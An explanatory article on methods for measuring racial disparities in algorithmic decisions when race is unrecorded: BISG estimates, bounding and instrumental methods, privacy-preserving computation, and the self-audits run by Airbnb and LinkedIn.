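Xin and colleagues prove that mislabelling people's race must narrow the estimated differences between groups if as many white people are labelled Black as Black people are labelled white. They describe the North Carolina errors as roughly balanced, which seems generous. The method labelled 140,072 Black voters white and 82,036 white voters Black, though the errors still narrowed the estimated gaps.

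The premiums in this study depend only on ZIP code, age and gender, so the study resembles the case of the original lender in Eastside and Westside. Weighting would probably have worked well here, though the researchers did not test it. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit scores, which may differ between races within a ZIP code, so the same labels could understate the gap at an actual insurer.

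### Calculating every possible gap

An auditor can calculate every disparity consistent with the data, instead of choosing one estimate. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how.

In Eastside, 80 of the 100 applicants are Black and 40 of the 100 got loans. Between 20 and 40 of those loans went to Black applicants, because only 20 applicants are white. In Westside, 20 of the 100 applicants are Black and 60 of the 100 got loans, so Black applicants received between 0 and 20 of them. Across both areas, the lender approved between 20 and 60 of its 100 Black applicants. It made 100 loans in total, so it approved between 40 and 80 of its 100 white applicants. The true gap in approval rates could be anything from 60 points in favour of white applicants to 20 points in favour of Black applicants.

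The general rule is that, among people with the same proxy values, the share who are both Black and approved must lie between these limits:

Lowest possible share = max(0, p + y − 1)

Highest possible share = min(p, y)

Adding up the limits over all proxy values gives the range for each group's approval rate and for the gap between groups. Kallus and colleagues prove that, for two groups, the gap's range cannot be narrowed without more data or another assumption, because every gap inside it is consistent with the data. The range is certain to shrink to a single number only if, for practically everyone, the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome.

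Better proxies can narrow the range a lot. If Eastside were 98% Black and Westside 2% Black, and their approval rates stayed the same, the gap would have to be between 16 and 24 points. In the single mixed area, where everyone's probability is 50%, the gap could be as large as 100 points in either direction.

The method assumes nothing about how race affects decisions, but it does assume that the racial probabilities are right for the people in the audit. Errors in BISG could therefore still put the true gap outside the range. A small dataset also adds sampling error, which Kallus and colleagues account for with a confidence interval around the whole range.

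They tested the method on about 15,000 US mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000, whose race was on record. They hid applicants' race and used county, income or both as proxies. The data had no surnames, so this was not a test of BISG. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them.

The researchers then assumed, in the income-only analysis, that the relationship between race and approval changes gradually as income rises. With this assumption, white applicants' approval rate had to be higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but the size of the gap remained very unclear.

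The results were better in a medical example, where an algorithm recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The researchers used records of 4,891 patients to measure how often each racial group got a high-dose recommendation when they needed one. Their best proxy was a set of gene variants, which are related to race and also predict the right dose. The ranges showed that the algorithm did worse for Asian patients than for others. Adding patients' current medications to the proxies also showed that it did better for Black patients than for everyone else combined. Even then, the ranges did not show whether it did better for white or Black patients.

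Platforms rarely have proxies that good. With names and addresses alone, the range of possible disparities will often be too wide to establish that a disparity exists, so it helps to check the range before acting on a single estimate.

### Bracketing the true gap between two estimates

An auditor willing to assume something about the direction of the errors can often do better. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, pairs the weighted estimator with a linear one, which is the slope from a regression of the outcome on the racial probability, without race labels. In the Eastside and Westside example, the approval rate rises by 20 points as the probability of being white rises from 20% to 80%. Extending that line from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 33 points.

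A gap of 33 points would be correct if approval depended only on race. Approving 33% of Black applicants and 67% of white applicants everywhere would produce the same approval rates of 40% and 60% in the two areas. The weighted gap of 12 points would be correct if approval depended only on area. If both matter, and both favour white applicants, the true gap is between 12 and 33 points.

Let W be 1 for white applicants and 0 for Black applicants, and let w be the estimated probability of being white. The two estimators are related to the true gap as follows:

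Weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, W | w)] / Var(W)

Linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, w | W)] / Var(w)

The covariance in the weighted formula is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the lender tends to approve white applicants more often than Black ones. The covariance in the linear formula is positive if, among people of the same race, the lender tends to approve those with a higher estimated probability of being white. When both are positive, the weighted gap is too small and the linear gap is too large, so the true gap is between them. When both are negative, the true gap is still between them, but the weighted gap is too large and the linear gap is too small.

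If the signs differ, both estimates are wrong in the same direction, so the true gap lies outside the range between them. This happens with Chen and colleagues' hypothetical lender, which favours the disadvantaged group within neighbourhoods but approves more people in the neighbourhood where the advantaged group lives. The true gap is 10 points, but the weighted estimate is 18 and the linear estimate is 115, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 100 points.

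The auditor therefore has to check the signs, which requires recorded race for at least some people. The study of US tax audits calculated BISG probabilities for taxpayers, then matched some of them to voter registration files that record race. The bracketing method gives a range, so the study put Black taxpayers' audit rate at 2.9 to 4.7 times everyone else's. Even the low end is a very large disparity, so the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, though the conclusion does depend on the matched voters being a good enough guide to other taxpayers.

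Elzayn and colleagues extended the result to other measures of fairness, such as differences in error rates. They tested it on voter records and on COMPAS, a widely used dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants. The bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

### Using surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues aim for a single estimate instead of a range. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), starts from BISG probabilities but replaces the assumption behind weighting. Weighting requires race to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname and address, whereas BIRDiE requires surname to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race and address. Both assumptions can also account for other recorded characteristics, such as age.

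Suppose two surnames are equally common among a lender's applicants in one town. Of the applicants named Hill, 90% are Black and 10% are white, and of those named Marsh, 10% are Black and 90% are white. The lender approves 42% of the Hills and 58% of the Marshes. If the names themselves make no difference, the Black approval rate (b) and the white approval rate (a) must satisfy two equations:

0.9b + 0.1a = 42%

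0.1b + 0.9a = 58%

The only solution is 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a gap of 20 points. Weighting would give a gap of about 13 points. Surname serves here as an instrument, a variable that is related to race but affects the outcome only through race. Real data contain thousands of surnames, and BIRDiE fits a statistical model to all of them, so having many names helps.

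McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file by estimating the gap between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG-based estimator gave 24.1 points, while their preferred version of BIRDiE gave 48.5, reducing the error by about 80%.

This is the most impressive result of the three methods, but party registration is a favourable test because voters choose their own party and can't be turned away for their names. BIRDiE's assumption fails if, for example, recruiters or rental hosts treat Black people with distinctive surnames worse than other Black people. McCartan and colleagues say the assumption is credible, with name-based discrimination as the main exception.

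Broad racial categories are another source of error. An Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than other Asian Americans, so in a lending audit the surname would help predict approval even among Asian applicants. The researchers suggest addressing this with extra data on which names belong to which ethnic groups. Like the other methods, BIRDiE also depends on accurate BISG probabilities.

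The researchers have since applied BIRDiE to US tax records, which contain no information on race. They found that far fewer Black and Hispanic taxpayers than white and Asian taxpayers claim the tax deduction for mortgage interest, and that differences in home ownership do not fully explain this. Nobody can check these estimates directly, because the true figures are unknown.

### What a small sample of self-reports adds

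A small sample of people who state their race can give a direct but imprecise estimate of the gap. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen applicants answer, including 120 Black and 600 white applicants, with approval rates of 44% and 56%. The estimated gap is 12 points, plus or minus about 10, so the sample can't distinguish a gap of about 2 points from one of about 22. For a group with only ten members in the sample, the estimate would be almost useless.

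The same answers are more useful when combined with the estimates for everyone else. An auditor can use them to check whether the BISG probabilities are well calibrated for this population and to check the covariances that the bracketing method relies on. Establishing that a covariance is positive usually takes fewer answers than measuring it accurately, so a sample too small to measure the disparity may still be large enough to justify the bracket.

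Volunteers may not resemble the rest of the population, though. LinkedIn could trust only the direction of its corrected survey figures. This is mildly encouraging for a method that needs only the signs, but data from volunteers could give the wrong signs too.

Sometimes no calculation can make up for missing race data. In the single area where everyone's probability is 50%, weighting estimates a disparity of zero, thresholding produces no estimate, and the linear estimator has no slope to measure. BIRDiE also fails, because every surname has the same racial mix. Only records or self-reports of race could reveal the 20-point gap.

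Suppose a platform approves half of the people with each combination of surname and area, and a group never makes up more than half of any combination. The data are then consistent with any approval rate for that group, from 0% to 100%. Small groups are often close to this situation. For example, BISG rarely gives Native American or multiracial people a high probability of belonging to their own group. To get a credible figure for these groups, many platforms will need to ask users their race or ethnicity.

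## How can group totals be computed without exposing anyone's race?

A company that publishes only group totals can still reveal one person's race. Suppose an employer tests its hiring software on 200 applicants and reports that 31 of them are Black. One applicant, Dana, then withdraws, and the employer repeats the test and reports 30. Anyone who knows that only Dana withdrew can tell that Dana is Black. If the employer had instead summed BISG probabilities and the total had fallen from 31.4 to 30.7, the same person could have subtracted to find Dana's estimated probability of being Black, 70%.

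Comparing totals in this way is known as a differencing attack. A minimum group size doesn't prevent it, because each of the employer's totals covers about 200 people. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, LinkedIn therefore requires more of its product teams than a minimum number of records. They also need approval for each new measurement and may not repeat a test with only a few records changed.

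Such rules work only if someone enforces them, so companies also use mathematical protections. Some limit what a result can reveal about one person, and others hide the data during the calculation. An audit needs both, because the result would have revealed Dana's race even if the calculation had been perfectly secret.

### k-anonymity and p-sensitivity

Airbnb protects its audit data with k-anonymity and p-sensitivity. k-anonymity requires every record to match at least k − 1 others on features that could identify someone, such as city and age. The invented records below are 3-anonymous.

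| City | Age | Perceived race |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 30–39 | Black |
| Denver | 30–39 | Black |
| Denver | 30–39 | Black |
| Boise | 40–49 | White |
| Boise | 40–49 | White |
| Boise | 40–49 | Asian |

The three Denver records all have the same entry for race, so someone who knows that Ana is 34 and lives in Denver can learn her race even though they can't tell which record is hers.

p-sensitivity addresses this problem by requiring each set of matching records to contain at least p different values of the sensitive feature, which here is perceived race. The Denver records contain only one value, so they fail even when p is 2. The company could replace the cities with "western US" and the ages with "30–49". All six records would then match and would include three races, but an auditor could no longer compare the two cities.

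Merging the records doesn't prevent differencing. If Carla joins and the company publishes an updated table with four Black people instead of three, anyone who knows that Carla is the new entry learns her perceived race. Each table satisfies both rules, because the rules apply to one table at a time. p-sensitivity with p set to 2 also permits a set of 100 matching records in which 99 people are Black and one is white, so a guess that any one of them is Black has a 99% chance of being right.

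### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit what any result can reveal about one person. If the employer had added noise to its totals, it might have reported 33 before Dana withdrew and 29 afterwards, and nobody could have worked out Dana's race from the change. The formal definition compares two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For every set of possible results S:

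P(result is in S, using one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result is in S, using the other)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with one dataset as with the other, so the result reveals almost nothing about the person. The limit rises to 2.7 times when ε is 1, and to 90 times when ε is 4.5. The epsilons of separate results add up, so two results with an ε of 1 each have a combined limit of 7.4 times. A company therefore has to limit how many results it releases as well as how much each one reveals. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes an ε of up to 1 as highly private, 2 to 10 as providing some privacy, and anything above 10 as providing little or none.

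LinkedIn uses differential privacy to protect the answers of members who have reported their race. Its method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. Software keeps each answer with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with another category at random. With k categories:

P(keeping the answer) = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

LinkedIn has six categories and sets ε at 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, the software keeps an answer with probability 90/95, or 94.74%. It has a 1.05% chance of changing the answer to any given one of the five other categories, or 5.26% in total. A record marked "Black" is therefore 90 times as likely if the member answered "Black" as if the member answered "white", which is the limit set by ε.

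This gives members only a little deniability. If 12% of respondents are Black, someone whose record shows "Black" after the random changes has a 92% chance of being Black. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 would be high if the noise were the only protection. They rely mostly on encryption and deletion to protect data during a test, and use the noise mainly to stop anyone from identifying survey respondents by comparing several tests.

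### Noise in each record or in the totals

LinkedIn uses local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's answer before calculating any totals. Central differential privacy adds noise only to the totals and is much more accurate. Suppose a company wants to count the Black people among 10,000 users, with the privacy parameter ε set to 1. If it randomly changes some of the yes-or-no answers and then corrects for the expected number of changes, the count has a standard error of about 96 people. If it counts the original answers and adds noise to the total, the standard error is about 1.4.

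Villeneuve and colleagues nevertheless recommend the local approach, because a person's phone can add the noise before sending anything. People then don't have to trust the company with their true answers. LinkedIn's version lacks this advantage because the company already holds its members' original answers and adds the noise itself.

Noise distorts results most for small groups. An error of 96 people is 8% of a group of 1,200 but 96% of a group of 100. Noise in the totals has the same effect on a smaller scale. An error of 1.4 hardly matters for a group of 100 but is 14% of a group of ten.

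Randomised response also mixes the groups. Suppose 10,000 LinkedIn members report their race and 100 of them are Native American. LinkedIn's settings would leave about 95 of those 100 answers unchanged but also relabel about 104 other people as Native American. More than half of the people with that label would belong to another group. If an algorithm served Native American members badly, the average result for people labelled Native American would be much closer to everyone else's than the true Native American average is.

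An auditor can correct for this on average, because the probability of each change is known. The number of people in a group is approximately:

(number with the label − 1.05% of all respondents) / (94.74% − 1.05%)

With about 199 people labelled Native American, this gives the right answer, 100. The same approach works for totals of outcomes, but the corrected figures for small groups remain noisy. In 2024, Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed a correction for the noise as future work, and Osoba and colleagues do not describe one in their 2026 account of the system.

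A smaller ε can therefore keep an audit from detecting bias against a minority it is supposed to protect. Villeneuve and colleagues point out that members of a small group might prefer weaker privacy if it allowed an auditor to detect bias against them. But they often have the most to fear from being identified, so a company shouldn't assume that they would agree.

### Splitting answers between organisations

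Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. One simple form is secret sharing. Suppose a survey company asks three people whether they are Black and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. It splits each answer into three random-looking numbers between 0 and 99, which add up to the answer if you keep only the last two digits of the sum. It then sends each of the three numbers to a different university.

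| | Answer | University A | University B | University C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 38 | 95 | 68 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 71 | 14 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 22 | 60 | 19 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 31 | 69 | 2 |

Each university adds up its own column and publishes the total. The three totals add up to 102, and the last two digits show that two people answered yes. Even if Universities A and B shared their numbers for Person 1, 38 and 95, they would learn nothing about that person's answer without University C's number.

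Meta adapted this technique to combine an outside survey of people's race with its own data on how its algorithms treated them. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) describes methods the company was then scoping and piloting. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) explains how the survey system would work.

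Instagram users who clicked on a notice in their feed went to a survey run by the pollster YouGov, which knew each of them only by a random ID. Meta kept the list linking these IDs to accounts but did not receive the answers. Three universities and Oasis Labs, a privacy company that helped design the system, were to hold the split answers as outside facilitators.

To audit an algorithm, Meta would calculate a value for each respondent, such as a classifier's score, and send the encrypted values to the facilitators under the random IDs. The facilitators would sum the values for a racial group, add noise and return the encrypted total for Meta to decrypt.

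No single organisation could link a person to an answer. The facilitators could do so only by combining all their shares and obtaining Meta's list. However, YouGov could keep the original answers for up to 30 days, and during that time YouGov and Meta could have identified respondents by combining their records. The system's privacy therefore depended on these organisations not colluding.

Meta did launch the survey. Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022) reported that users would see a single question about their race or ethnicity. It is much less clear whether Meta ever used the answers to measure a disparity. In a January 2023 progress report, Meta (2023) listed the survey among its advances but gave no results, although it said it was using BISG to measure ad delivery. Two months later, *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) did not mention the survey.

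Researchers have since shown that secret sharing can work with thousands of participants. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Web Browsing for Public Opinion* describes a project that collected secret-shared browsing data from nearly 8,000 people between August 2024 and February 2025. The project used the data to estimate support for the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, so it did not test the technology's use in racial audits.

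### Leaving the data on people's devices

A company can also leave personal data on users' phones and collect only statistics, an approach called federated statistics. The company sends the same query to many phones, each phone calculates an answer from its own data, and the company receives the combined result. The phones can add noise to their answers before sending them, and a cryptographic step called secure aggregation can hide the individual answers from the company's server.

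Apple used this method for a feature, released in 2022, that lets people in some US states store identity cards on their iPhones. The company wanted to know whether some groups had more trouble getting their cards approved. At the end of set-up, it asked users to share details such as their age range and sex, which it could use for 90 days. Users could refuse, or opt out later.

Villeneuve and colleagues do not mention race among the details Apple requested. The same method could support a racial audit, but users would first have to enter their race on their phones. Federated statistics may make people more willing to do that, but the method can't supply the race of those who refuse.

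The Partnership on AI discussed Apple's approach with 38 experts at two workshops. They concluded that the approach protects privacy but is not enough to deal with algorithmic bias, or even with all the risks of collecting demographic data. For example, it doesn't help a company choose racial categories that people recognise as their own.

The experts also worried about how the length of time a company keeps data affects small groups. Suppose 20 of 500 users belong to a small religious sect. If the company deletes data after 30 days, it might be able to analyse them as a group only if all 20 agree to take part in the same month. If it keeps the data for two years, more people can take part, but each phone may have to respond to many more queries, which makes its owner easier to identify.

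The white paper was not meant to assess how well Apple's audit worked, and it reports none of the audit's results. Apple helps fund the Partnership on AI and had an employee on its board at the time.

### LinkedIn's two-party calculation

LinkedIn considered two simpler designs before building its current system. It could have put all the data in one isolated location, or stored randomised survey answers in encrypted form and decrypted them for each test. Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that both would have meant storing sensitive data and analysing it in readable form. The second would also have left LinkedIn with a permanent table that deliberately listed the wrong race for some members.

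The current system divides the work between two teams. The tester, LinkedIn's responsible AI team, has a table of member IDs with six racial probabilities for each member. The product team has member IDs and the values to be tested, such as a 1 if its algorithm made an error about the member and a 0 if not. Neither team is supposed to see the other's data.

The tester first combines BISG estimates with the randomised survey answers. The survey answers would otherwise be easy to spot, because each gives a member a 100% probability of belonging to one group. The software lowers every probability above 82.5% to a value below that level and randomly distributes the difference among the other groups. LinkedIn chose 82.5% because 90% of members have a highest BISG probability below it.

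This step could affect small groups even more than randomised response. If a member's survey answer is "white", the probability assigned to that group falls by at least 17.5 percentage points, and if the software divided these evenly, each of the other five groups would gain 3.5. Among 1,000 survey respondents of whom 10 were Native American, the probabilities would add up to about 43 Native Americans. The effect on a whole test would be smaller, because most members' probabilities come from BISG and need no adjustment.

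Next, the two teams have to match their records without revealing their member lists. They use commutative encryption, which gives the same result whichever team encrypts an ID first. In a toy version, the tester raises each ID to the power of 3, the product team raises it to the power of 7, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the tester starts with member number 5, it gets 10, which the product team turns into 14. If the product team starts, it gets 17, which the tester also turns into 14. LinkedIn uses a far stronger version that nobody can feasibly reverse without the keys.

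The full calculation has six steps:

1. The tester encrypts its member IDs and racial probabilities with separate keys, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts these IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. The shuffling prevents the tester from recognising members by their position in the table.
3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and test values and sends them to the tester, which encrypts these IDs a second time.
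4. The tester matches the twice-encrypted IDs, joins the two tables and deletes the IDs.
5. The tester decrypts the racial probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the encrypted test values.
6. The product team decrypts the sums.

The fifth step uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by unencrypted numbers, without decrypting them. The weighted estimator uses both operations, but it also requires division, which this kind of encryption doesn't allow.

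LinkedIn gets around this by calculating the top and bottom of the fraction separately. Suppose three members are 90%, 20% and 50% likely to be Black, and an algorithm made errors about the first and third. The weighted error rate for Black members is (0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5), or 87.5%. The encryption works only with whole numbers, so the tester uses 9, 2 and 5 as weights, making the encrypted totals 14 and 16. (The product team supplies an encrypted 1 for every member, so that the tester can calculate the bottom total in the same way as the top one.)

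The tester then multiplies both totals by the same secret number, such as 37. The product team decrypts the results, 518 and 592, and divides the first by the second to get 87.5%. The original totals would give the same percentage, because the 37s cancel out.

The secret number only weakly protects the original totals, although Osoba and colleagues say it keeps the product team from learning them. The product team could divide 518 and 592 by their largest common factor, 74, to get 7 and 8. The true totals, 14 and 16, are twice these. Long totals usually share no large factor, so the same division would often recover them exactly or nearly so. A single pair of totals reveals little about any member, but two pairs from nearly identical tests could allow a differencing attack. The system's privacy therefore depends on LinkedIn's ban on such repeats.

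Some fairness tests also require comparisons, such as checking whether a score is above a cut-off. The product team makes these before encrypting anything, since it already has the scores. To measure statistical uncertainty, the tester repeats the calculation on about 1,000 random samples from the joined table.

LinkedIn tested its most complicated calculation on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers, and the encrypted results were correct to within 0.0003. The system is fast enough for routine use. In the 2024 benchmarks, it processed two tables of a million records each in about eight minutes, and two tables of 20 million each in less than an hour. But testing and debugging the software took at least ten times as much work as it would for a comparable system run by one party.

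The encryption keys exist only in the computers' working memory, and the software destroys them at the end of each session. It never creates a key for decrypting member IDs. LinkedIn deletes all the member-level data used in the test, including the encrypted copies, and keeps only the totals. Members can opt out of these measurements in their privacy settings.

### What encryption doesn't fix

Encryption hides racial estimates but doesn't make them more accurate. LinkedIn's system calculates the weighted estimator, so it has that estimator's errors. The random changes and reduced probabilities add further errors.

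The secrecy has a gap in the fifth step, where the tester can read each member's racial probabilities, though not the member's ID. Someone with a rare surname in a small ZIP code may have a recognisable set of probabilities, so the tester could run BISG again and look for a match. A match would reveal that the person was in the test, but not their test value. Badrinarayanan and colleagues list keeping the probabilities encrypted throughout as a future improvement.

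A bigger limitation is that both teams work for LinkedIn. If they shared their data and keys, they could link members' racial probabilities to their test values. LinkedIn also has members' names and locations, so it could run BISG without using the secure system. The cryptography makes casual misuse by employees much harder, but it can't stop LinkedIn from changing its own rules. Meta's survey design offered stronger protection against this, because Meta would have needed outside organisations to break their promises too. As described, neither system lets outsiders verify that the company ran the right calculation on the right data.

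## What have Airbnb and LinkedIn found by measuring themselves?

Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black had a lower booking success rate than guests perceived as white, by 2.7 percentage points in 2021 and 1.4 points in 2023. LinkedIn reported in 2026 that it had tested two of its ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. Airbnb's result is easier to interpret because Airbnb published a figure for each group, while LinkedIn published only its conclusion.

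### The 2015 experiment on Airbnb

Outside researchers measured discrimination on Airbnb before the company did. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, created 20 guest accounts without photos that were identical except for their names. Ten had distinctively white names and ten had distinctively Black names. In July 2015 the researchers sent about 6,400 messages to hosts in five US cities, asking whether a listing was free on a weekend in September. They chose the account at random for each host. Hosts said yes to about 50% of messages from guests with white names and about 42% of those from guests with Black names.

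Edelman and colleagues assigned the names to hosts at random, so the names themselves must have caused the gap. They caution that a name can suggest social class as well as race. The gap was similar for cheap and expensive listings, and both Black and white hosts discriminated. The gap disappeared among hosts who had recently had a Black guest, which suggests that only some hosts discriminated. The researchers had hoped to collect about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts.

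Black travellers were also describing refusals under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. Airbnb completed a civil rights audit in 2016 and later set up a permanent anti-discrimination team. In 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse, developed with the racial justice organisation Color Of Change, to measure how its real guests fared.

### How Project Lighthouse works

The method is set out in a technical paper by Airbnb's own team, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*. They chose to study perceived race, and ruled out BISG because their internal research had found it too inaccurate to measure the gap precisely. The process has six steps:

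1. Airbnb's team counts how many of each US guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software makes these records k-anonymous by replacing exact counts with averages and removing unusual guests. In the paper's example, guests with one and two rejections both end up with 1.5, and a guest with 11 acceptances drops out.
3. The software gives each record a random ID and discards the link to the guest's account. It puts the IDs, first names and profile photos in a file that only an outside partner can decrypt.
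4. People working for the partner look at each name and photo, record the race they perceive, and send back only the IDs and races.
5. Airbnb's software joins the races to the booking records and deletes the IDs. If everyone in a set of matching records has the same perceived race, it changes one of the entries.
6. The team calculates acceptance rates for each group. The system deletes the records after 30 days.

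Airbnb lets users opt out in their privacy settings. For those who don't, the biggest weakness is that the partner sees their names and photos. Basu and colleagues consider it highly likely that someone at the partner would match these photos to public ones. They think an Airbnb employee is much less likely to alter the software to keep the link between accounts and IDs, but doing so would reveal the perceived race of everyone in the dataset.

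### How much precision does anonymisation cost?

To find out, Basu and colleagues simulated booking requests in which a new feature, given to half of the hosts, reduced the acceptance gap by a known amount. They then anonymised the records and used a regression to estimate the reduction, repeating this about 1,000 times for each combination of settings. The table shows their results for 400,000 requests and a true reduction of 1 percentage point.

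| k | Average estimated reduction | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anonymisation) | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Anonymisation makes the estimates too small, by 3.4% when k is 5 and 11.3% when k is 100. It also makes them less precise. When k was 5 or 10, the smallest change that an experiment would detect at least 80% of the time grew by up to 20%. Basu and colleagues concluded that a k of 5 was workable because running an experiment for longer makes up for the lost precision.

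Ordinary sampling error is a much bigger obstacle. Even without anonymisation, with a standard deviation of 0.49, an experiment with 400,000 requests would reliably detect only changes of about 1.4 points or more, which is half the gap Airbnb later found in 2021. The simulations also assumed that every guest's group was known, so they leave out any mistakes by the partner in judging how hosts would see a guest. Anonymisation would probably reduce accuracy more in a study of individual regions, where fewer guests have matching records.

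### Airbnb's results

Airbnb publishes its booking success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after a guest clicks "Reserve". The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 attempts. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added figures for 2023.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
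| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

(Airbnb's 2022 announcement gave 94.4% for Latino guests. This is probably a typing error, because the same announcement describes the gap between Black and white guests as the widest.)

The 2021 gap of 2.7 points is much smaller than the 8 points in the 2015 experiment, but the two are not comparable. In the experiment, Edelman and colleagues sent enquiries from accounts with no photos, and a host had to answer each enquiry. Most Airbnb reservations go through Instant Book, which confirms them without the host deciding (Skift, 2022). With the alternative, Request to Book, the host has 24 hours to accept. If 60% of each group's attempts used Instant Book and all of those succeeded, an overall gap of 2.7 points would mean a gap of almost 7 points among the requests that hosts decided.

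The Spokesman-Review reported that guests perceived as Black or Latino used Instant Book less, largely because many had no reviews or were new to Airbnb. Hosts can restrict Instant Book to guests with good reviews, and guests without reviews are also less likely to succeed in booking generally. The booking gap therefore has several possible causes, and Airbnb's figures do not measure how much of it comes from hosts rejecting guests because of their race.

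By 2023 the gap in booking success between white and Black guests had fallen from 2.7 points to 1.4, which Airbnb describes as nearly cut in half. The improvement looks smaller if you compare failure rates as a ratio. In 2021, 8.6% of booking attempts by Black guests failed, compared with 5.9% for white guests, a rate 46% higher. In 2023 the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%, a rate still 37% higher. If Black guests' failure rate had fallen only in proportion to white guests', the gap would still have narrowed to about 1.7 points, so roughly three-quarters of the narrowing reflects the general decline in failures.

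### Did Airbnb's changes narrow the gap?

Airbnb has changed several parts of its booking process:

- **Photos:** Since 2018, hosts have seen a guest's profile photo only after accepting the booking. Airbnb estimated that this removed less than half a percentage point of the gap between Black and white guests, or about a fifth of it. Hosts could still see first names, which had been enough to produce a gap in the 2015 experiment.
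- **Instant Book:** Some hosts accepted instant bookings only from guests whose previous hosts had all recommended them. In November 2022 Airbnb began to loosen its definition of a good record, which it expected to let at least 5 million more people use the feature.
- **Reviews:** Airbnb made it easier for people travelling with the person who booked to get reviews of their own.
- **Unanswered requests:** Airbnb made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts would leave fewer of them to expire.

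These changes plausibly helped, especially the last, which could reduce failures for every group. But comparing 2021 with 2023 can't show how much they helped. Travel was recovering from the pandemic, and the mix of guests, the number of available listings and the share of guests with reviews may all have changed. Airbnb also made hundreds of other updates, and it attributes the higher success rates to "a number of factors".

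Airbnb could separate these causes with a randomised experiment, giving a new feature to half of its hosts and comparing the racial gap in each half. Basu and colleagues simulated this kind of test. The 2024 update contains no such result for the changes it credits, but Airbnb estimates in it that updates informed by Project Lighthouse supported hundreds of thousands of bookings over two years.

Airbnb does not appear to have released newer figures. In September 2026, its web page about the project still had the heading "2024 update".

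### LinkedIn's survey and its three measures

LinkedIn has self-reported race for the few members who answered its voluntary survey, but they are not representative of its membership. An internal analysis found that 34.6% of white respondents and 33.4% of Black respondents held senior roles. When Osoba and colleagues instead used estimated race for a random sample of US members, the figures were 23.3% and 21.9%. The racial gap was similar, but survey respondents were much more likely to hold senior roles. LinkedIn therefore relies mainly on BISG, and calculates all its measures with the weighted estimator and its encrypted two-party system.

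The simplest measure is the burden of false positives. Suppose a model flags members for further review, and some of the flags turn out to be wrong. Let p be the probability that a member belongs to a group, and let F be 1 for each member flagged wrongly and 0 for everyone else:

False-positive burden = (sum of p × F) / (sum of p)

LinkedIn looks for a large difference between the groups with the highest and lowest burdens. Osoba and colleagues call the burden a false positive rate, but it is the number of wrong flags divided by everyone in the group, while the usual rate divides by only the people who should not have been flagged. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people each receive 50 wrong flags, both have a burden of 5%. But if 500 people in one group and 250 in the other should not have been flagged, the usual false positive rates are 10% and 20%.

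LinkedIn's second measure checks whether a ranking puts people in the right order. It compares neighbours in the list, using a relevance score that LinkedIn observes afterwards and adjusts so that different searches are comparable. Let a be the probability that the higher-ranked person belongs to group A, and b the probability that the person just below belongs to group B:

Average relevance gap = (sum of a × b × (higher person's relevance − lower person's relevance)) / (sum of a × b)

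A negative result means that, on average, the people from group B were more relevant than the people from group A ranked just above them. This would suggest that the system ranks group B too low.

The remaining measure concerns the people who use a ranking rather than those who appear in it. It gives each list a quality score, known as normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when the most relevant items are near the top:

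DCG = sum over positions n of (2^relevance − 1) / log₂(n + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the actual list / DCG of the best possible order

If a list contains one relevant item, its NDCG is 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.5 when it comes third. LinkedIn then averages these scores for each group of viewers, again weighting each viewer by p.

### The two production tests

LinkedIn used the relevance-gap measure on a system that ranks members. It compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, combined into one group, with everyone else. None of the top six ranks showed a statistically significant negative gap, whichever group was on top. LinkedIn concluded that the system had low bias.

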